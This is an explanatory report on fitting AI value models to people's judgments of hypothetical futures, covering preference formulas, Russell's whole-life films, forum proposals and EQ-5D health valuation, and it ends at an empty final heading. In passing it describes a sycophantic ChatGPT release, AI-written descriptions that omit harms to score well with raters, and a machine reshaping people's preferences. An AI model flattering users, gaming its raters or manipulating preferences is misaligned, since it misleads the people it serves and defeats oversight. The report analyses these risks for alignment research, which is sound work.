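# Asking people to judge hypothetical futures in order to teach AI systems human values

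## Why ask people to judge futures that do not exist

The human judgments used to teach AI systems what people value usually concern present, familiar situations, so they leave open what people would want in a very different world. One proposed way to address this is to ask people to judge hypothetical futures. A developer describes or simulates courses of events that have not happened, asks people which they would rather see, and fits a mathematical function to their answers. The function can then score outcomes that nobody has judged, and an AI system can use the scores to choose between actions.

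Asking people to judge hypothetical futures draws on a broader idea, that a machine should learn human values by asking about them because nobody can write them down. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then researchers at OpenAI, gave an early statement of this idea in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They define human values as roughly whatever causes people to choose one option over another, corrected by reflection, and consider these values too complex for simple rules. They propose asking people many questions about whether an action or outcome is better or worse, training a model on the answers, and then training the AI system to do well according to that model. They add that the model will be accurate only where it has applicable data to generalise from, so the questions must change as the system learns to do new things.

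### Fitting a value model to judgments

A value model is a function, V, that gives any outcome a single number. Papers on scoring a chatbot's replies call it a reward model. The people who judge are raters, and a query is whatever a rater judges, usually a pair of options. Pairs are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

The standard formula for pairs goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as the logistic function (an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1) of the difference between the two scores:

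$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V(A) - V(B))}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either. If A leads by one point, the rater picks A about 73% of the time, and this rises to 88% for a two-point lead and 98% for a four-point lead. Under this formula, people can choose inconsistently, and they do so most often when the scores are close.

The developer has recorded choices but no scores, so fitting uses the formula in reverse, looking for the V that makes those choices most probable. Suppose a candidate V scores A two points above B, which gives A a probability of about 0.88 of being chosen. If the rater chose A, the penalty is small (the logarithm of 0.88 is about −0.13). If the rater chose B, the penalty is large (the logarithm of 0.12 is about −2.13). A computer adjusts V to make the average of these logarithms as high as possible. For chatbots, as Liu,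 Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, V is often itself a language model, with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

Liu and colleagues take a typical query from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on chatbots, in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source. The rater prefers the second answer, and V changes accordingly.

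The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of its predictions, and a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The deep-learning text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the score reflects whatever aspects of the options the raters were using on the cases in the sample. It is not guaranteed to reflect the same aspects outside that sample.

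### What people judge today

The feedback used to train current AI systems consists mostly of judgments about replies to the kinds of requests users already make. Companies publish little detail about it, and the best-documented collection is an open one from the chip maker NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 pairs of answers from 17 language models to requests that real people had sent to chatbots. Nearly half the pairs respond to general requests, and the rest involve computer code, science and mathematics, or languages other than English. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them judged each pair on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The newest requests date from April 2024.

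Wang and colleagues discarded any pair on which even the three closest raters differed by more than two points, because they thought the task was too subjective or some raters had missed something. That rule is sensible for chatbot answers. For questions about what sort of world to live in, it could throw away much of what researchers wanted to learn.

Disclosures from the leading laboratories point the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions paid workers who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may train on users' interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and it worked with experienced professionals to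 create data representing real knowledge work. Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is unknown what share of the preference data still comes from people rather than from other AI models.

People's judgments can mislead even when they concern replies in front of them, in conversations they started themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside several other changes, and the resulting version of ChatGPT flattered people and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. The company withdrew it within days and concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that users' clicks can favour agreeable answers.

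### Two value functions that agree about the present

A small invented example shows why more feedback of the present kind may not help with an unfamiliar future. Suppose an outcome has only two features that matter: how content the people in a town are, and how much say they have in running it, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Suppose also that in every town anyone has seen the two go together. Two candidate value functions are

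$$V_1 = 2 \times \text{contentment} \qquad V_2 = \text{contentment} + \text{say}$$

| Outcome | Contentment | Say | V₁ | V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town in decline | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary town | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Thriving town | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Town run entirely by machines | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The two functions give identical scores on the first three rows, so they predict the same probability for every choice among such towns, and no number of those comparisons could distinguish them. They differ only on the last row, a town whose people are delighted with their lives but decide nothing. V₁ ranks this town above every other in the table and predicts that 98% of raters would prefer it to the ordinary town. V₂ ranks it below the ordinary town and predicts that 27% would prefer it.

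An AI system that had learned V₁ would work towards the future in the last row, and nothing in its training data would count against doing so. Asking one rater to choose between the ordinary town and the machine-run one could have largely settled whether V₁ or V₂ was right. A rater is about forty times more likely to choose the ordinary town under V₂ than under V₁.

Real features never match this perfectly, and the small mismatches can distinguish V₁ from V₂, but only with many answers. Suppose the gap between contentment and say differs by only a tenth of a point between the two towns in a pair. The predictions of V₁ and V₂ then differ by at most 2.5 percentage points, and telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 answers.

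*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that if two reward functions produce the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless as long as every function that fits the data leads to the same result in the application. In the example, a system that only ranks ordinary towns can use either V₁ or V₂, but the choice matters when it has to rank something else.

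In principle, comparisons can carry all the information a planner needs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a paper on what raters can and cannot observe, restates a result of Skalse and colleagues about trajectories, which are sequences of states over time. If raters choose as the formula assumes, and we know their choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories, we can calculate the value of every trajectory up to an added constant. That is enough to determine the best course of action. In practice, the choice probabilities for most pairs are missing.

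### Can a model do without the unfamiliar cases?

There is practical evidence that value models do badly on off-distribution cases, meaning cases unlike those they were trained on. NVIDIA engineers training a reasoning model, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), found that prompts unlike the reward model's own data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, because the scores had become inaccurate. Larger reward models handled these prompts better. The engineers therefore trained only on prompts from the reward model's dataset, and left out mathematics, which other checks could score more reliably. Robotics has a similar problem. *GIFT* (2026) describes a robot that learns from demonstrations in only some of the situations it will meet. It can end up with a reward function that fits all the demonstrations but doesn't capture what the person intended.

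Keeping to familiar situations is a good approach for training a chatbot, but it doesn't work for a system whose own actions may create unfamiliar ones.

A more hopeful reply is that a model will extrapolate correctly if its sense of what resembles what is human enough. For example, a robot penalized for stealing candy should infer that it must avoid similar acts too. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this idea with short written descriptions of actions. They collected human ratings of the actions on aspects of value such as fairness and honesty, taught models the ratings for some actions, and tested them on others. The closer a model's similarity judgments were to people's, the better it did on the unseen actions. But their theoretical analysis also found that errors in how a model relates new cases to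 old ones do more damage than equally large errors in how it relates the old cases to each other. This is a problem for the machine-run town, because people may not know whether it is more like a thriving town or a comfortable prison until someone makes them think about it. In that case, there is no human similarity judgment for the model to share.

Another option is to wait and ask people about each new situation when it arrives. Irving and Askell lean somewhat towards this. They argue that a safe fallback, doing nothing, usually exists, and that a system facing a possibly catastrophic choice can delay and gather more data. This works only if the decision can wait and the system can detect that the question is open. But V₁ scores the machine-run town at 10, with nothing to mark that score as less reliable than the others.

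### The remedy in six steps

The remaining option is to ask in advance, by giving people futures to judge. A future here means any course of events that has not happened, whether presented as text, pictures, a simulation or a story. Every version of the proposal has the same six steps, and the difficulties arise at different steps.

1. **Choose the futures.** Someone, or some algorithm, decides what to ask about. In the town example everything depended on somebody thinking of the machine-run town. The quality at stake is coverage, meaning how well the queries represent the range of futures that the value model will later have to score. Algorithms can help. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, have a robot work out from its lessons which features of a task its teacher conveyed poorly, and aim its queries at those. In simulation this beat a standard method of choosing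 queries by up to 30.8% when queries were few. It presupposes, though, a list of features to be unsure about.

2. **Produce them.** A person writes the future, or a simulator or another AI model generates it. Cost first enters here. Two chatbot answers cost almost nothing to make, whereas a believable account of a changed society may take an expert days, and a simulation is only as good as its model of what happens next.

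3. **Present them.** The rater reads, watches or walks through the future, alone or beside a rival. Wording enters at this step. Irving and Askell expect different ways of asking to interact differently with human biases, and suggest that "Do you prefer A or B?" may be less accurate than the same question asked in the light of a particular argument. In a user study Merker and colleagues attached an explanation to each query, directing the person's attention to the features in doubt, and recovered the person's preferences significantly better. An explanation that can focus attention can presumably also steer it.

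4. **Collect the judgments.** Cost enters again, since people are slow and expensive compared with computers. Lambert puts a smaller contract for ordinary preference data at about $500,000, typically with six weeks of deliveries, and expects to throw away a good part of the early batches. Judging a future should take longer than judging a chatbot's reply. Raters may also lack the knowledge to foresee what a described future would involve, or the time to think it through.

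5. **Fit the model.** The pairwise formula treats a rater's inconsistency as random scatter around a true preference. A change of wording that pushes most raters the same way is no scatter, and the fitting procedure has no means of telling it from a value. Whatever went wrong in the presentation ends up inside V.

6. **Use the model.** A developer can use V to rank a handful of options that people have already thought of, or can set a powerful system to search for whatever scores highest. The second use is much more demanding, because an imperfect V will have some outcomes that it scores far too well, and a search tends to find them. Liu and colleagues describe the usual protection for language models, a penalty that keeps the system close to its earlier behaviour. The same penalty holds the system back from the unfamiliar territory that the futures were supposed to cover.

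The choice of futures therefore matters most at the first step, and wording matters most at the third. Cost affects the second and fourth steps and in practice limits how many futures anyone can ask about. An error at any of these steps passes into the fitted model, and the last step determines how much harm it can do.

Ten cases follow, and the same six steps apply to each.

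## Judging a whole future: Russell's two films and a utility function learned from descriptions

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his account of human preferences on judgments of complete lives in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping AI under human control. He asks the reader to imagine two films, each showing a whole future life in full detail. The life a person would pick after watching both is the one they prefer.

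Russell uses these films to define what a machine should try to predict, and doesn't expect anyone to make them. In a passage of the book quoted in Gardels's magazine article *Human-Compatible AI*, he proposes that machines learn to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer", and treat the predictions as highly uncertain. The evidence would come from ordinary behaviour, which Russell takes to include requests, permissions, social structures and even doing nothing in *If We Succeed* (2022).

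### Why whole lives and not moments

In reinforcement learning, AI systems learn by trial and error. Designers usually attach a reward to each step, and the system tries to maximize the total. People don't seem to value their lives that way. In Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Russell describes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Russell suspects that this may be perfectly rational. People can relive a terrible hour in memory for decades, and a score for that hour alone would miss most of the harm.

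The order of events can matter too. Two lives could have the same twenty good years and the same twenty bad ones, but one starts well and the other ends well. The yearly rewards add up to the same total, yet many people would firmly prefer one life to the other.

Judging whole futures also lets people express preferences that a narrow goal leaves out. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell calls a request for coffee "a little local manifestation" of a much larger set of preferences. The person wants coffee, but not if fetching it means emptying their bank account or killing somebody. Choosing between two films that differ in both the coffee and the bank account would show some of those wider preferences.

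This generality makes the values harder to learn. Suppose each year of a forty-year life can go in one of ten ways. Giving each kind of year a reward takes ten numbers, but giving each possible life its own value takes 10⁴⁰. People could never judge that many lives, so any practical method has to assume some structure that lets a judgment of one life help estimate the value of others.

An AI system also never chooses between two certain lives, because its actions only change the odds. *If We Succeed* therefore defines our objectives as "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of possible futures, each with a probability. Choices among lotteries reveal how strongly a person prefers one life to another. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain life as a librarian and a gamble with a 70% chance of life as a concert pianist and a 30% chance of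 life as a coal miner. Then the librarian's life sits 70% of the way up the scale from miner to pianist. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if they assigned such a number, called a utility, to every outcome and maximised its probability-weighted average.

### What the viewer doesn't know

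Alignment researchers use the term ambitious value learning for learning a person's utility function completely enough to hand it to a powerful machine. Russell thinks machines will probably never have enough information for that, especially about things nobody has experienced. In the Preposterous Universe interview, he points out that long books list human needs, but none records what colour people would like the sky to be, because nobody has ever changed it.

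Often the person doesn't know either. Russell has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others can't bear to be near, and he says he couldn't work out by thinking which group he belongs to. A school leaver choosing between mining and librarianship is in much the same position. The films don't solve this problem, because watching another man enjoy durian wouldn't show Russell whether he would enjoy it himself, and making a film of Russell enjoying it would require someone to know already that he does.

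The viewer's tastes may also change. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book posted on an online forum, Russell turns to whole lives partly because what people want changes from minute to minute. A film of a whole life smooths over these changes, but a sixteen-year-old who watches it is judging years they will live at sixty, with different tastes. Russell asks, but does not answer, whether the machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average of them.

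Russell's response to this ignorance is to make the machine uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off. A machine that considered both V₁ and V₂ possible would check with someone before building the machine-run town from the previous section, whose people were delighted with their lives but decided nothing. The safeguard works only if V₂ is among the possibilities the machine considers, and Russell grants that covering every possible structure of human preferences is "a tall order".

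### Somebody has to cut the film

A year has about 5,800 waking hours. A film that showed one hour of each year would omit the rest, and a rater would still need eighty hours to compare two forty-year lives. According to the forum summary, the possible lives are also too many and too detailed for any person or computer to consider in full, so something has to narrow them down, and it is unclear where to start.

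Whoever chooses what to show raters partly decides their verdict. A film of the machine-run town could spend its hours on the happy families and never show an election, because none takes place. A rater would then be judging only contentment, and the fitted value model would look like V₁ even if the rater cared a great deal about having a say. Adding a scene in an empty council chamber might reverse the answer. Some argue that no way of representing a future is neutral. Russell's definition avoids the problem by assuming that the films contain everything, but any real query has to omit almost all of a future.

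### Pausing the machine to ask a person

A proposal on an AI safety forum adapts a programming trick to use a human rater as an AI system's utility function. A programmer who can't get a function to work can make the program pause whenever it reaches that function, then work out a sensible answer by hand and type it in so the program can continue. The AI system would likewise send a person a description of a possible future, wait for a number, and use that number as the future's utility.

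People answer slowly, so the system would also learn a fast approximation of their judgments from the answers it already had. It would search for plans that scored well on the approximation, ask a person to judge the most promising ones, and use the replies to correct the approximation. It would also ask whenever it was unsure or the stakes were high. In this report's terms, the approximation is a value model and the search chooses the queries.

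Another forum user objected that the system can't communicate the whole predicted history of the universe and has to pick a compact description. That description could score highly because the plan is good, or because it omits the bad parts and words the rest persuasively. The author replied that raters could refuse to score a future if its description is too long to understand or too thin to judge. For example, a sensible rater would refuse to score "The AI makes a ton of paperclips" because the sentence leaves open whether the Earth survives. The system would then have to provide a fuller description, in which the Earth survives, the AI doesn't take over, no creature is tortured and creatures are generally satisfied.

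Refusing to judge works well when the rater notices a gap in the description, because it keeps a guess about a vague sentence from being recorded as a considered judgment. It also pushes the system to describe futures in terms people understand. This was the author's answer to another worry, that an AI might think in concepts with no human equivalent.

But a rater can't refuse because of something they haven't thought of. The list of assurances about paperclips is itself a hand-written account of what matters, and it includes only what its writer thought of. The machine-run town would satisfy nearly all of it, and whether the town counts as a takeover depends on how one defines the word. Raters miss a persuasive omission because the description looks complete.

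Refusal also leaves some futures without scores, and the planner still needs a rule for handling them. If it avoids them all, it will keep to futures that people can easily describe and assess, which are mostly futures like the present. Sometimes it can't avoid them, because every available course, including doing nothing, leads to a future that nobody can evaluate. If the planner uses its approximation instead, a model that learned only from the easier cases will be scoring the ones people declined to score.

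The user who raised the objection also suggested checking descriptions against experience. People would report their happiness every day, and the part of the system that writes descriptions would be rewarded when the score given in advance matched the happiness that followed. The user conceded that this would miss delayed harms, harms nobody ever discovers, and a system that manipulates people's happiness directly. The check also works only for futures that somebody lives through.

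### Describing what a very capable AI might do

A second forum proposal asks people to judge actions, which are easier to describe than whole futures. *Idea: build alignment dataset for very capable models* notes that the reward models used for chatbots have no training data about systems with superhuman abilities. The dataset would consist of scenarios, each with descriptions of several actions an AI might take, most of them beyond human ability. People would rank the descriptions by desirability. The author hopes this would extend current methods to somewhat superhuman systems but doubts it would work for vastly superhuman ones.

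An earlier dataset shows why the author wanted something new. For *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), workers wrote pairs of short first-person scenarios, one clearly more pleasant than the other. The instructions were to avoid controversy, set aside personal opinions, and not make either scenario extreme. These rules are good for collecting labels that everyone accepts, but they exclude the futures on which people would disagree and most of those that differ much from everyday life.

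Writing the new dataset would be hard, because contributors would have to write plausibly about abilities that nobody has and think carefully about what good behaviour would look like in each case. The author expected this to bore people and suggested making it a game, in which some players choose actions for a fictional AI, rank them, and learn from a game master what happened next. The judgments would then at least have consequences, though ones the game master made up.

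Someone at OpenAI who worked on such datasets replied that they liked the idea, but advised starting very small and hiring contractors. They said its main weakness was that people playing a superintelligent AI draw their situations and responses from a very different distribution than the one such an AI would meet. The dataset would cover only what its writers could imagine, and the value model would have to extrapolate from there. Another reply was that if the extrapolation problem needs solving anyway, fairly mundane examples of ethical behaviour would probably be enough.

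The author also thought the descriptions could serve directly as training text. That now looks like a serious use, though a risky one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models can come to behave roughly as their training text portrays AI.

### What a person judges in an excerpt

Nobody can show a rater a whole future, so raters see parts. Someone who watches an excerpt may judge what happens in it, or may judge how wisely the people in it are acting, given where things are heading. Russell's complete films would mostly avoid this ambiguity.

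The usual assumption is that raters add up the rewards in the excerpt, a sum called the partial return. The main alternative is regret, which measures how far the excerpt fell short of the best possible course. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, and let $B(s)$ be the best total anyone could still collect from situation $s$ onwards. Then

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t \qquad\qquad \text{regret} = \sum_t \Big[ B(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\big(r_t + B(s_{t+1})\big) \Big]$$

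where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over whatever might happen after the step. Each term of the regret is the best total available before a move minus the best total to expect after making it.

A delivery game illustrates the difference. Each move subtracts a point, each coin adds one, and reaching the goal adds 50 and ends the game. A van is five moves from the goal, so its best possible total is 45. In excerpt A, it drives three moves straight towards the goal and collects no coins. In excerpt B, it drives three moves away from the goal and collects a coin on each.

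| | Partial return | Best total still available at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: towards the goal | −3 | 48 | 0 |
| B: away, with coins | 0 | 42 | 3 |

With these numbers, the pairwise formula from the previous section gives opposite choices for two raters who want exactly the same things. A rater who adds up rewards picks B about 95% of the time, and one who goes by regret picks A about 95% of the time.

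A developer who wrongly assumes how raters choose will learn the wrong values. Suppose the developer knows the penalty for a move but not the value $c$ of a coin, and assumes that raters add up rewards. The raters actually go by regret and choose A 95% of the time. Fitting their answers requires $-3 - (-3 + 3c) = 3$, which gives $c = -1$, so the model learns that coins are bad.

Described futures could easily cause the same confusion. A rater who sees the first ten years of a society that grows rich by exhausting its farmland may be judging those ten good years or where the society is heading. Complete futures remove this ambiguity if chance plays no part. No reward remains to be collected at the end, so regret equals the best total from the start minus the partial return, and both measures rank two futures with the same beginning in the same order. When chance plays a part, the two measures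 can differ even for complete lives. For example, winning the lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may have been a mistake in both cases.

### Training people to judge in one way

Most research tries to find out how people judge excerpts and then builds that into the fitting. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed how people judged. They taught volunteers the rules and point values of a delivery game like the one above and had them choose between pairs of short excerpts. Some volunteers saw each excerpt's partial return or regret. Others learned to calculate one of the two, with worked examples and practice, before judging 50 pairs. Another group received no such training but was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial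 return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Control groups were asked "Which path do you prefer?" or a similarly neutral question.

The researchers then fitted a reward function to each group's answers, let a program act on it, and judged by eye, from graphs, how often the program played nearly as well as possible.

| Method | Target | People in group | Did answers move to the target? | Did the learned reward function improve? |
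|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
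| Reworded question | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

So people can learn to judge in a prescribed way, and this often helps. But volunteers who had learned to add up rewards did so faithfully, and their answers still produced a worse reward function than the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the mathematics, because if people judge by adding up rewards, their answers don't determine the rewards well enough. Their conclusion that every kind of training led to better reward functions overlooks this case. Training in regret failed to carry over to a new game, and they suspect that it tired people out. In the new game, untrained volunteers still fitted the regret model better than trained volunteers fitted partial return, which suggests that people who see an excerpt naturally pay attention to where it leads.

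In a final experiment, the researchers added tunnels that moved the van to a random place and asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?". The question was supposed to focus people on the points in the excerpt and the position at its end, but it significantly moved them towards regret.

The groups were small, and the significance tests compare individual judgments, so in most of the experiments hundreds of answers rest on nine or ten people. I'd also be cautious

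 about carrying the method over to described futures. The researchers hold that their training changes only how people express their values, and in the game this is easy to believe, because the researchers had handed out the point values themselves. Nobody can hand out the point values of a future society. Training raters to judge it by one rule might then change the values along with the way people express them, with no correct answer to check against. The study also offers a small example of what happens to refusals in practice: volunteers could answer "can't tell", and the researchers left those answers out.

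### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects the assumption, made throughout this report so far, that people's preferences between options show what they value. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, reasons and social norms, and that a ranking of options discards most of that content. It recommends that AI systems follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards.

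Part of the argument is that some values have no common scale. Suppose someone can't choose between life as a librarian and life as a miner. Often, a slightly better wage for the librarian doesn't settle the matter. No utility function can represent this, because if the two lives have equal scores and the raise adds any value, the better-paid librarian must score higher than the miner. A rater allowed to refuse the comparison would probably do so, but a fitted value model would rank the two lives anyway.

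Losing the reasons matters most when the next case is unfamiliar. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) tests language models on this with queries that describe someone choosing between two AI agents. One agent's decision combines a deep value with a surface preference, and the other's combines the opposing pair. We can't tell from the choice alone whether the person cared about the value or the preference, just as we couldn't distinguish V₁ from V₂ using choices among ordinary towns.

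A defender of Russell has a good answer to some of this. Russell uses "preference" in a technical sense that covers, in his words, "anything from pizza to paradise". Someone who would give up comfort to keep a promise will pick the film in which they keep it, so moral reasons do influence the choice. The machine can also learn from people's explanations, because Russell counts whatever people write and say as evidence. Standards for social roles need judging too. A standard for assistants negotiated today may be little help in deciding whether machines should run a town, and somebody will have to compare the world with that standard to the world without it.

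Russell also denies that his approach imposes a single set of values. In his exchange with Gardels he argues that a machine could keep a separate model for each person and maximise the sum of everyone's utilities. A decision affecting only Chinese people would then reflect their values, and likewise for Americans. Where the two groups conflict, he says, somebody has to make trade-offs whether or not a machine is involved. That is true, but adding up utilities requires a way of comparing one person's with another's, which *If We Succeed* lists as an open problem.

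The defence is weakest for values that have no common scale. Russell's machine can be unsure how the librarian's life compares with the miner's, and it will then be cautious, but it assumes that more evidence could remove the uncertainty. If there is no fact about which life is better for this person, the machine will keep asking a question that nobody can answer.

People's preferences can also adapt to their circumstances. Russell worries that a machine might gradually change people's preferences until they were easy to satisfy, as propaganda already does. Asking people to judge the two films has an advantage over asking them how satisfied they are. Residents of the machine-run town would report being delighted, but a viewer who judges the town before moving there still has the tastes of someone used to having a say. The machine would therefore gain nothing by changing the residents' tastes,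 though it could still gain by changing the viewer's.

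## Valuing described states of health: the EQ-5D questionnaire

Health economists have asked the public to judge described lives for more than thirty years, and public bodies use the answers when deciding which medicines to pay for. The economists avoid the problem of Russell's endless films by keeping the description very short. Patients tick five boxes to describe their health, and members of the public say how many years of life they would give up to avoid the state those boxes describe.

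The EuroQol Group, an international network of researchers, wrote the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire. It asks about five dimensions of health: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems through slight, moderate and severe problems to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to fund, has published the pain question as an example. Its options range from "I have no pain or discomfort" to "I have extreme pain or discomfort".

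Five levels on five dimensions make 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states. Researchers write each state as five digits, so 21111 means slight problems with walking and no other problems, and 55555 is the worst state on the form. A value set gives every state a number. Full health scores 1, being dead scores 0, and a state that people consider worse than death scores below 0. Economists multiply this number by the years spent in the state to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so five years in a state worth 0.6 equal 3 QALYs. NICE divides a treatment's extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings and compares the result with a threshold.

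### Trading years of life for health

The main way to get these numbers is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks someone to compare ten years in a described state with a shorter life in full health, and changes the length of the healthy life until the person finds the two equally good. Suppose they settle on seven years. A year of full health counts as 1, so the healthy life is worth 7, and ten years in the described state must be worth 7 as well:

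$$10 \times v = 7 \times 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = 0.7$$

The time trade-off produces the same kind of number as the gamble between lives in the previous section, using years instead of odds, with death and full health as the fixed points. It assumes that a year is worth the same whenever it comes. Someone who cares little about the distant future readily gives up the last few years, so their answer makes the state look worse than they think it is.

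Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in a severe state, so they would prefer even the shortest healthy life to those ten years. In these cases the interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten years in the severe state and asks how many years of full health alone would be as good as all twenty. If the answer is four, then 10 + 10v = 4, where v is the value of a year in the state, so v = −0.6. The lowest possible answer is zero years, which gives a value of −1.

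Economists call this combination the composite time trade-off. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* reports an early test on 121 people, in which the method avoided the arbitrary rescaling of negative values that older versions required. Answers for severe states bunched at −1 and 0, which suggests that people approach the task in different ways.

Many countries add a discrete choice task, in which people see two states side by side and pick the better one. *Estimating the EQ-5D-5L value set for the Philippines* describes 196 such pairs, split into 28 sets of seven, with one set for each participant. These choices are quicker to make, but like comparisons of chatbot answers, they reveal only differences between scores. They can show that one state is much worse than another, but not whether either is worse than being dead. A value set must score being dead as zero, so researchers combine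 the choices with time trade-off answers or leave the choices out.

### Which states people judge

Writing the states takes almost no work because the form generates them, but the interviews are expensive, so nobody tries to have all 3,125 states judged. The EuroQol Group's standard protocol uses 86, arranged in ten blocks of ten, and each participant values one block. Every block contains eight intermediate states, one very mild state with a slight problem on a single dimension, and 55555. The total is 86 because there are 80 intermediate states, and the blocks share the five possible mild states and 55555.

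A statistical procedure picks the intermediate states before the first interview so that a regression can estimate the effect of every level of every dimension. This differs from algorithms that choose each query based on earlier answers.

In *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023) set out the plan for a new UK value set. They could conduct more interviews than usual and had to decide how to use them. In India's valuation study, collecting more answers on the same states had not improved the regression's predictions, but adding states had. The UK team therefore added 16 states in two new blocks, chosen from 64 extra states in the Indian study because they gave the lowest prediction error. This brought the total to 102, still only about 3% of the states the questionnaire can describe.

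Critics of an earlier value set for England complained that its states were not the ones patients usually report. Rowen and colleagues reply that choosing common states biases the value set and does not improve predictions, even for common states. A likely reason is that problems tend to occur together in common states, and a regression can't separate the effect of immobility on value from the effect of pain if the two always worsen together. Ordinary towns were uninformative about V₁ and V₂ for the same reason.

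The UK interviews took place between January and September 2023. According to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), 1,200 adults took part, 1,102 of them by video call, and the sample matched the population on age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group. Under the study plan, each was to receive £50. Participants first practised by valuing wheelchair use and three other states, then valued their block of ten. This gave about 12,000 answers, including 1,200 for 55555 and roughly 100 for each intermediate state.

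As a quality check, the software flags an interview if the participant spends under five minutes in total on the ten states, so a participant can pass after an average of thirty seconds weighing up ten years of life in each state. At the end, participants see the states ranked by their own answers and mark any they would now reconsider. The researchers drop those answers without asking for new ones.

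### Filling in the other states

The regression assumes that each problem takes a fixed amount off the score, whatever else is wrong with the person:

$$V = 1 - (d_{\text{mobility}} + d_{\text{self-care}} + d_{\text{activities}} + d_{\text{pain}} + d_{\text{anxiety}})$$

Each deduction $d$ depends on the level and is zero for no problems. The other four levels on each of the five dimensions give 20 deductions to estimate, which are enough to score every state the form can describe.

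For example, the value set that the UK used before 2026 is based on interviews from 1993. It belongs to an older version of the questionnaire, which has three levels for each of its five dimensions and therefore 243 states.

| Dimension | Some problems | Extreme problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.069 | 0.314 |
| Self-care | 0.104 | 0.214 |
| Usual activities | 0.036 | 0.094 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.386 |
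| Anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.236 |

The old set also subtracts 0.081 if the person has any problem at all, and a further 0.269 if any problem is extreme. Someone with some difficulty walking, some trouble with usual activities, some pain and some anxiety scores 1 − (0.081 + 0.069 + 0.036 + 0.123 + 0.071) = 0.620. If the anxiety becomes extreme, the score falls to 0.186. The worse anxiety accounts for 0.165 of that fall, and the extra deduction for the other 0.269.

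The researchers estimated the size of that extra deduction from the data, but they chose to make it the same regardless of which problems are extreme or how many. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) point out in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that the deduction applies to 211 of the 243 states, and that 210 of those score below 0.5.

For the new UK set, the researchers used a random-effects Tobit model. Participants couldn't give a value below −1, so the Tobit part treats an answer of −1 as meaning "−1 or worse". The random effects separate each person's general tendency to give high or low values from the differences between the states. For example, someone who hates giving up any years of life will value all ten states highly.

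The new set puts 55555 at −0.567, close to the old −0.594. But *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the research organisation OHE, reports that anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for relatively less, while pain still counts for the most. Attitudes to mental health may have changed since the 1990s, but the questionnaire and the interview method changed too, so the shift doesn't measure attitudes alone.

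### How well does the regression predict states nobody judged?

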